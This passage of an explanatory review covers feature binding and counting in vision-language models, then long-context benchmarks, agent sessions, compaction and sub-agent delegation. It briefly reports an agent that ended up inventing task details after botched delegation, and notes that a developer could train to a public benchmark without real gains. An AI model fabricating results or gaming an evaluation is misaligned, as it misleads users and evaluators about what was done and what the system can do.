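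Results on the search task were similar. Both copies trained on images with one target and were nearly perfect on new images of that kind. When the researchers added more targets, which should have made it easier to find one, only the pointing copy still did well. It also attended much less to distractors than the original model had.

The pointing copy received far more information in training, because it learned every object's place and features while the direct copy learned only the answer. Further comparisons partly control for this difference. Replacing the coordinates with dots gave worse results, and so did writing each description before its coordinates, although that version contained the same information. Stating a position first seems to help the model retrieve the right features, which fits the two steps that Assouel and colleagues found.

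Causal tests show that Molmo-7B, which its developers had already trained to point, moves its attention from object to object. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced its attention to one object with its attention to a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, disabling a few attention heads that control this search sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling random heads did little harm.

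Haputhanthri and colleagues say that pointing eliminates binding errors, but they measured success at counting and search, not how often a model attached a colour to the wrong shape. Pointing also makes counting easier because the coordinates in the answers are numbered in order, so the model only has to repeat the last number as its total. Both copies struggled to count objects in real photographs, even in groups no larger than those in training, though pointing still helped with larger groups. The original Qwen model did very badly when given the pointing instructions without the training.

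### The price of shared features

A model that represents "red" the same way for every red object can recognize a red penguin without having seen one. With eight colours and eight shapes, it needs 16 vectors, one for each feature, instead of 64, one for each combination. Campbell and colleagues argue that this sharing also makes objects easy to confuse. In Qwen2.5-VL, the similarities between objects fitted a system of shared features (correlation 0.93) much better than one with a separate representation for each combination (0.63).

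Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, describe a related trade-off mathematically. In their simplest model, two items count as similar if they lie within a certain distance of each other, and b is the share of all items that lies within that distance of any given one. To test generalization, the model must say which of two items is closer to a new one. If only one is within range, it chooses correctly, and otherwise it guesses. Its chance of being right is

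1/2 + b − b².

To test identification, the model sees n items and must say which of them is identical to a probe. Each of the others is also within range with probability b, and the model guesses among all the items in range. Its chance of being right is

(1 − (1 − b)^n) / (nb).

| Share of items that count as similar | Generalization, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Identification, 5 items | Identification, 10 items |
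|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| 10% | 59% | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 39% | 20% |

A wider range helps the model generalize, up to 50%, but makes identification worse, especially with many items. For large n, identification falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. Because this decline is smooth, the formula doesn't explain why accuracy stayed high up to five objects and then dropped. Nurisso and colleagues also treat each item as a whole, with no separate colour and shape, so their result covers confusion between similar items but not illusory conjunctions.

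The same tension appeared in a network trained on photographs of birds. As training put more weight on judging how closely species were related, the network got better at that and worse at identifying species. Some of this would happen in any network, because more weight on one task leaves less for the other.

The fine-tuning results suggest that the trade-off applies mainly when a model handles all the objects at once. Campbell and colleagues had predicted that training on scenes with many objects would reduce a model's errors only by making it rely less on shared features, and therefore generalize worse. The copy of Qwen2.5-VL that answered directly did generalize badly, although nobody checked whether its features had changed. The pointing copy handled larger groups and combinations of colour and shape absent from its training, but its answers get longer with every object. The counting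 tests stopped at 15 objects, so they don't show whether a pointing model would lose its place among hundreds.

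## Million-token prompts and long agent sessions in current models

GPT-2 accepted 1,024 tokens in 2019. Leading models now accept about a million, roughly ten times the length of the first Harry Potter book, and some developers advertise windows of 10 or 100 million (Sandlund, 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management*). Most of the experiments described so far used models that are small or at least a generation old, so they can't show how much of a million-token window the best models of 2026 can use. These models can now find a specified passage nearly anywhere in the window, but they are much less reliable when they have to combine facts from the whole input, or when the input builds up while they work.

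Older tests no longer separate the leading models. RULER (2024) extended the usual search for a hidden sentence with tasks such as tracking a variable and finding the most frequent words. In Sandlund's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 95.4% on RULER at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens. NoLiMa (2025) made the search harder by removing words shared by the question and its answer. For example, a model might have to identify who has been to Paris when the only clue in the text is that someone lives beside the Louvre.

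### The sixth poem out of eight

Developers now often report scores on a test called multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). A long conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about rain, each answered with a different poem, mixed in with requests for other pieces, such as a poem about snow. The last message asks the model to repeat the sixth poem about rain. The model has to recognize the rain poems, keep track of their order and copy the right one.

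The eight poems interfere with each other, much like the changing values in Wang and Sun's experiment, and the question again specifies which one is wanted. A model that recognized all eight poems but chose among them at random would be right one time in eight.

The score is an average match ratio, which measures how closely the model's text matches the correct text. A score of 76% doesn't mean the model got 76% of the items right, although some news reports call the score accuracy.

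### Scores at up to a million tokens

The table gives percentage scores on the second version of MRCR with eight competing pieces, grouped by prompt length in tokens.

| Model | Score published | 128K–256K | 256K–512K | 512K–1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2026 | 10.8 | – | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 45.4 | – | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | February 2026 | 58.5 | – | 32.6 |
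| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 63.9 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 91.9 | – | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 79.3 | – | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 59.2 | – | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | – | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 100.0 | 96.3 |

The February scores come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic took the scores for the Gemini models and GPT-5.2 from Context Arena, an outside evaluator. The September scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model. The scores for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 are secondhand. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives the 36.6%, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the 79.3% and 59.2% in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*. The 32.2% also comes from a secondhand account of Anthropic's results.

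Developers ran the test under different conditions. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, which favours its models slightly. Anthropic averaged five runs of Opus 4.6 at a fixed setting that allowed 64,000 tokens of reasoning. When the model controlled the length of its reasoning, at maximum effort, it scored 93.0% in the shorter band and 76.0% in the longer one. Anthropic's launch announcement uses the 76.0% figure, which is why reports give both 76% and 78% for the same model.

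Some of the longest prompts also exceeded the one-million-token limit for Anthropic's customers when counted in Claude's tokens. Anthropic ran these prompts internally and found that leaving them out changed the score by no more than one percentage point.

Who runs the evaluation can matter more. OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-5.2 in the shorter band, about six points above Context Arena's result. According to R&D World, Google's score for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens was 26.3%, compared with Context Arena's 24.5%.

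The improvement in the longest band is much larger than any of these differences. OpenAI's models went from 36.6% to 96.3% in about six months. On this test, GPT-6 Astra can now use nearly as much input as it accepts, though its score still fell by 3.7 points from the middle band to the longest. It is less clear whether competing models can do the same, because OpenAI left their MRCR entries blank. MRCR is also public, and a program can generate any number of similar items, so a developer could train a model on this kind of search without improving other uses of long inputs.

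### Tracing links through a graph

GraphWalks tests whether a model can reason across a long input as well as find something in it. The prompt lists thousands of one-way links between points named with random strings of letters and digits. In one kind of question, the model must name a point's parents, meaning every point that links to it. In the other, it must do a breadth-first search, following the links outwards from a starting point and naming the points exactly a given number of steps away.

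Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and D→E. The parents of D are B and C, which a model can find by searching the list for links that end in D. The only point exactly two steps from A is D. To find it, the model first has to find B and C, then search for links that start at either of them.

The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct (precision, P) with the share of correct answers that it found (recall, R):

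F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the model names only B as a parent of D, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.67.

For each kind of question, Anthropic tested its models on 100 problems of about 256,000 tokens and 100 of about 1,024,000. It published the averages for all 200 problems and for the shorter 100, so the average for the longer 100 can be calculated. For example, Opus 4.6 averaged 41.2% on all the breadth-first problems and 61.5% on the shorter ones, so it averaged 2 × 41.2 − 61.5 = 20.9% on the longer ones.

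| Model and question | 256K tokens | 1,024K tokens (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, parents | 95.1% | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, breadth-first | 61.5% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, parents | 81.0% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, breadth-first | 44.9% | 6.3% |

Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at repeating the right piece of text from up to a million tokens, but only about 21% at following links through a list of similar length. The longest lists slightly exceeded the context window that Anthropic offers customers, which may have lowered the second score.

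GraphWalks scores from different sources may not match, because Anthropic changed the test. When no nodes fit the question and the model correctly says so, the public scoring rule gives it zero, but Anthropic gave it full marks. Anthropic also reworded the breadth-first questions, which had left unclear whether nodes closer than the specified distance counted.

A high retrieval score is also a poor predictor of how well a model counts. At 320,000 tokens in Sandlund's tests, GPT-5.4 still scored 95.4% on RULER, but its score on Oolong, which requires labelling and counting records, had fallen to 47.9% from 71.8% at 10,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.3% on MRCR, could likewise do well or poorly on such tasks. In MRCR, the model is told which passage to find and only has to copy it. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can notice that two passages conflict, combine hundreds of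 them, or recognize the relevant one when the question uses different words.

### A lower score in a newer model

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% on MRCR at up to 256,000 tokens, compared with 91.9% for Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz believes Opus 4.6 got its score by using a very large reasoning budget in a way Opus 4.7 doesn't support. If so, Opus 4.7 may have kept the ability to find the passage but spent less effort searching for it.

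Opus 4.6's scores only partly fit this explanation. It did as well when its reasoning length was left up to the model as it did with a fixed budget of 64,000 tokens, so the fixed budget wasn't necessary. Opus 4.7 may still have reasoned much less on the same items. Comparing how many reasoning tokens the two models used would test this.

Opus 4.7 did not get worse at every long-input task. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 58.6% on GraphWalks breadth-first problems of 256,000 to a million tokens. If Anthropic's earlier test used the same mixture of lengths, the score rose by 17 points while the MRCR score fell by more than 30. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, nearly doubled the score for multi-hop reasoning over a million tokens. That comparison must use a different test or set of lengths, because nearly doubling 58.6%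 would take the score above 100%. A newer version can be better at one kind of long input and worse at another, so a developer choosing a model for long documents needs a test close to the intended task.

### Office tasks with more and more to read

An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search of an email account, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each result usually stays in the prompt, so the input grows as the agent works, and its contents depend partly on the agent's own actions.

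*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures how agents cope with this growth. It uses 15 tasks, one of which is to collect exam dates from a course website and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. It enlarges the material for each task without changing the instructions, for example by adding courses, announcements and irrelevant messages. A task's length is the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see all the necessary material.

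Each model attempted five random versions of every task at each length, for a total of 75 runs. A program compared the final state of the files and accounts with the correct state, and a run counted as a success only if everything matched.

| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
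| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

The published average of 68.1% for Claude leaves out the longest tasks. Over all seven lengths in the study, it is 60.5%.

Part of this decline comes from dropped text rather than overload. When a run exceeded a model's context window, Zeng and colleagues removed the oldest text. On 128,000-token tasks, Claude's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, because it called tools repeatedly, partly to recover what had been removed. Gemini 3 Flash didn't have this problem, since its runs on the same tasks averaged 101,000 tokens, about a tenth of its window, but its success rate still fell to a third of what it was on 8,000-token tasks.

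Accumulated errors could explain much of the rest. Zeng and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of length, but a longer task also has more courses or products to process. If a task of 128,000 tokens were equivalent to 16 tasks of 8,000, all of which had to succeed, Claude's 96.0% would become

0.96^16 = 52%,

compared with the observed 34.0%. GPT-5.2's 72.0% would become about 0.5%, far below the observed 38.7%. The calculation exaggerates the extra work, since some of the added material is irrelevant and some failures have nothing to do with the amount of material. Even so, the falling scores alone don't establish overload.

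### How the longer runs failed

The records of individual runs are better evidence of what went wrong. Zeng and colleagues identified four kinds of failure that they rarely saw in short tasks, and they give an example of each.

In the exam task, an agent used the dates on the course website but ignored those in emails, so its timetable was incomplete. Another agent had instructions to keep the column names in an existing file. It never opened the file and wrote its results under different names.

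A third agent had to list all products in an online shop that met certain conditions. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. The models that counted only the first few hundred records in a list of 2,000 failed in a similar way. More generally, the number of tool calls stopped rising once tasks reached about 96,000 tokens, even though the material kept growing. Models that read more tool output tended to succeed more often.

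The last example is a failure at the use stage. An agent selected the right record and correctly found that a machine had a vibration reading of 1.61, but later wrote it down as 2.46.

Zeng and colleagues tested models that have since had several successors, so the percentages are out of date. Running LOCA-bench on GPT-6 Astra would show whether the model's nearly perfect retrieval extends to this kind of work.

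### Requests spread over several messages

Models can fail even in short conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split complete requests from existing tests into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several messages. The first piece always gave the general aim. A school mathematics problem might begin with "How many eggs does Anna have left?", and later messages would add that she bought three boxes, that each held 12 eggs and that she broke five.

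In Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* study, Laban and colleagues found that performance across six kinds of task was on average 39% lower when models received a request over several turns instead of all at once. Performance dropped even in conversations of only two turns, so filling the context window can't be the cause. The researchers concluded from more than 200,000 simulated conversations that models often guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it after new information arrives.

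They also separated aptitude, roughly a model's score on its best attempts, from unreliability, the gap between its best and worst attempts at the same task. finisky's *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper* reports that aptitude fell by about 15% while unreliability rose by 112%. Most of the loss therefore came from failed attempts at problems the models could still solve. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that mistakes in a model's history lead to further mistakes.

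The problem has shrunk only a little in newer models. In an update, Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onwards and found a 33% loss in accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. This figure is probably an average, despite the "up to" in the headline, because the article compares it with the earlier average of 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python coding tasks. Laban suspects that real users cause larger losses than simulated ones, because real users also change their minds.

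A false belief can persist in the same way during an agent's work. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, while playing the original Pokémon game, spent many hours looking for tea to give a guard. Players need tea in the 2004 remake, but the guard in the original accepts lemonade.

When a conversation goes wrong, the researchers recommend asking the model to summarize all the requests so far and starting a new conversation from that summary. This gives the model the complete request in one message and removes its earlier wrong answers. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, proposes condensing the history automatically in the background.

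### Summarizing the history

The automatic version of this is called compaction. When a session reaches a set length, the system prompts the model to summarize it and replaces the older text with the summary. Anthropic added compaction to Opus 4.6 so that a session could continue beyond the context window.

A summary has to leave things out before anyone knows which details will matter. OpenAI gives two programming examples of such details: why an earlier repair failed and how a component behaves. After several rounds of summarizing, the model is working from a summary of summaries. As with a recurrent state, an omitted fact is lost unless the system has kept the original text elsewhere.

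Compaction can still help, because it lets an agent continue when it would otherwise have to stop. Anthropic tested Claude models on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The system summarized the session whenever it reached 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of Opus 4.6's window. As Anthropic raised the total allowance from 1 million to 10 million tokens, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 answered more questions correctly, with most of the gain on the hardest ones. The older Sonnet 4.5 did not improve. Because every session used summaries, the test measured the benefit of searching for longer but not how much information the summaries lost.

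Zeng and colleagues compared compaction with other methods on LOCA-bench tasks of 128,000 tokens. The table gives success rates.

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Deleting old reasoning | 37.3% | 28.0% | 12.0% |
| Summarizing the history | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
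| Reporting how much space is left | 41.3% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| Keeping notes in files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Calling tools from code | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

Each model had 75 runs per method, so one run changes the result by 1.3 percentage points. With compaction, Gemini and DeepSeek each succeeded in two more runs and GPT-5.2 in two fewer, differences that could easily be chance. Compaction also had little opportunity to help the first two models in the table, because their system summarized the history only after 200,000 tokens. Their runs without management averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, so many probably never reached that point. DeepSeek's system summarized after 100,000 tokens. With compaction, DeepSeek's runs grew from an average of 191,000 tokens to about 1.5 million, but it completed only two more tasks.

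Calling tools from code was the only method that clearly helped all three. The agent writes a program that fetches the data, processes it and returns only the result. Such a program can go through every page of a product list instead of stopping after the first 100 items, and the list never enters the prompt. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the software. As in the counting tasks, though, code can't judge what a message means.

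### Keeping the full text within reach

A system can also keep the original material outside the prompt and let the model fetch parts of it when needed. This approach, called retrieval, avoids having to decide in advance what to discard. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes that carry over when its context window fills up, and can search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from the notes. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature that would later become the default for Astra.

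Retrieval misses information when the model doesn't search for it or searches with the wrong words. An agent that has forgotten a requirement has no reason to look it up. The search can also fail to find text that is still there, as the embedding models did on LIMIT.

Zeng and colleagues tested notes kept in files, which are the closest measured equivalent. With the notes, GPT-5.2 succeeded in four more runs out of 75 and Gemini 3 Flash in seven more, but DeepSeek succeeded in two fewer. With so few runs, only the Gemini result suggests a real benefit. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 is better than earlier models at using such notes across sessions, so results for older models may underestimate the method.

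### Dividing the work among sub-agents

The third way to limit what one model has to read is to have a main agent delegate parts of a task to sub-agents. Each sub-agent starts with an empty context window and returns only its answer to the main agent. In Anthropic's BrowseComp tests, a main agent that could only assign work to sub-agents scored 86.6%, compared with about 83.8% for the best single agent. With 1,266 questions, that difference is borderline statistically significant. Each sub-agent also had its own 200,000-token window, so the system could read more in total.

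Delegation fails when the main agent doesn't pass on what a sub-agent needs. When Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's agent software, which offers sub-agents and compaction, its success rate fell from 34.0% to 26.7%. In some runs, Claude started many sub-agents to collect information about quizzes but didn't give them the tools to access it. Claude then had to do the work itself with much of its context already used up, and eventually invented some of the details.

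Sandlund found that other models also delegated badly without training. GPT-5.4 sometimes passed the whole question on unchanged, or tried to read an entire document that was too long to fit in one context. Opus 4.6 divided documents more sensibly but created so many sub-agents that a test of 100 questions cost more than $300, and it still counted too many items.

Sandlund therefore fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, to delegate, using examples of documents divided in suitable ways. The model had only two tools, one to read a chosen part of the document and one to start a copy of itself with a new instruction. Each copy could hold at most 8,000 tokens.

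When order doesn't matter, as in counting, each agent splits its part of the document between two sub-agents until the parts are small enough to read, and then adds the counts they return. When order matters, as in tracking a variable, an agent reads one part, updates the current value, and passes that value and the rest of the document to the next agent. To avoid counting a record twice or missing one that crosses a boundary, each agent handles only the records that begin in its part, reading past the end of the part if necessary to finish the last one.

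The table compares this system with GPT-5.4, which received each document in full and reasoned at medium effort. Scores are percentages.

| Document length | RULER, GPT-5.4 | RULER, sub-agents | Oolong, GPT-5.4 | Oolong, sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10K | 95.4 | 94.9 | 71.8 | 60.6 |
| 40K | 95.4 | 92.9 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| 80K | 95.4 | 88.5 | 53.9 | 56.1 |
| 160K | 92.9 | 86.8 | 55.6 | 46.4 |
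| 320K | 95.4 | 85.8 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

Sandlund concludes that his model performs as well as GPT-5.4 on Oolong once documents exceed 40,000 tokens. This is roughly right, although his model was 9 points behind at 160,000 tokens and each score is based on only 30 questions. The result is still striking because his model is much smaller, processes at most 8,000 tokens at a time, and was trained on documents of at most 14,000 tokens. Its computation also grows only in proportion to document length, unlike with full attention.

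On RULER, dividing the text lost information in some tasks but not others. The model found hidden items every time, even at 320,000 tokens, because one sub-agent could find each item and report it. Its score for tracking variables fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 64% at 320,000, as a value had to pass through a longer chain of agents. Its score for identifying the most common words fell from 100% to 18%. Sandlund attributes this to how the sub-agents shortened their reports. For example, if each one lists only the ten most frequent words in its part, a word that ranks eleventh in every part can be the most common in the whole document but appear in none of the lists.
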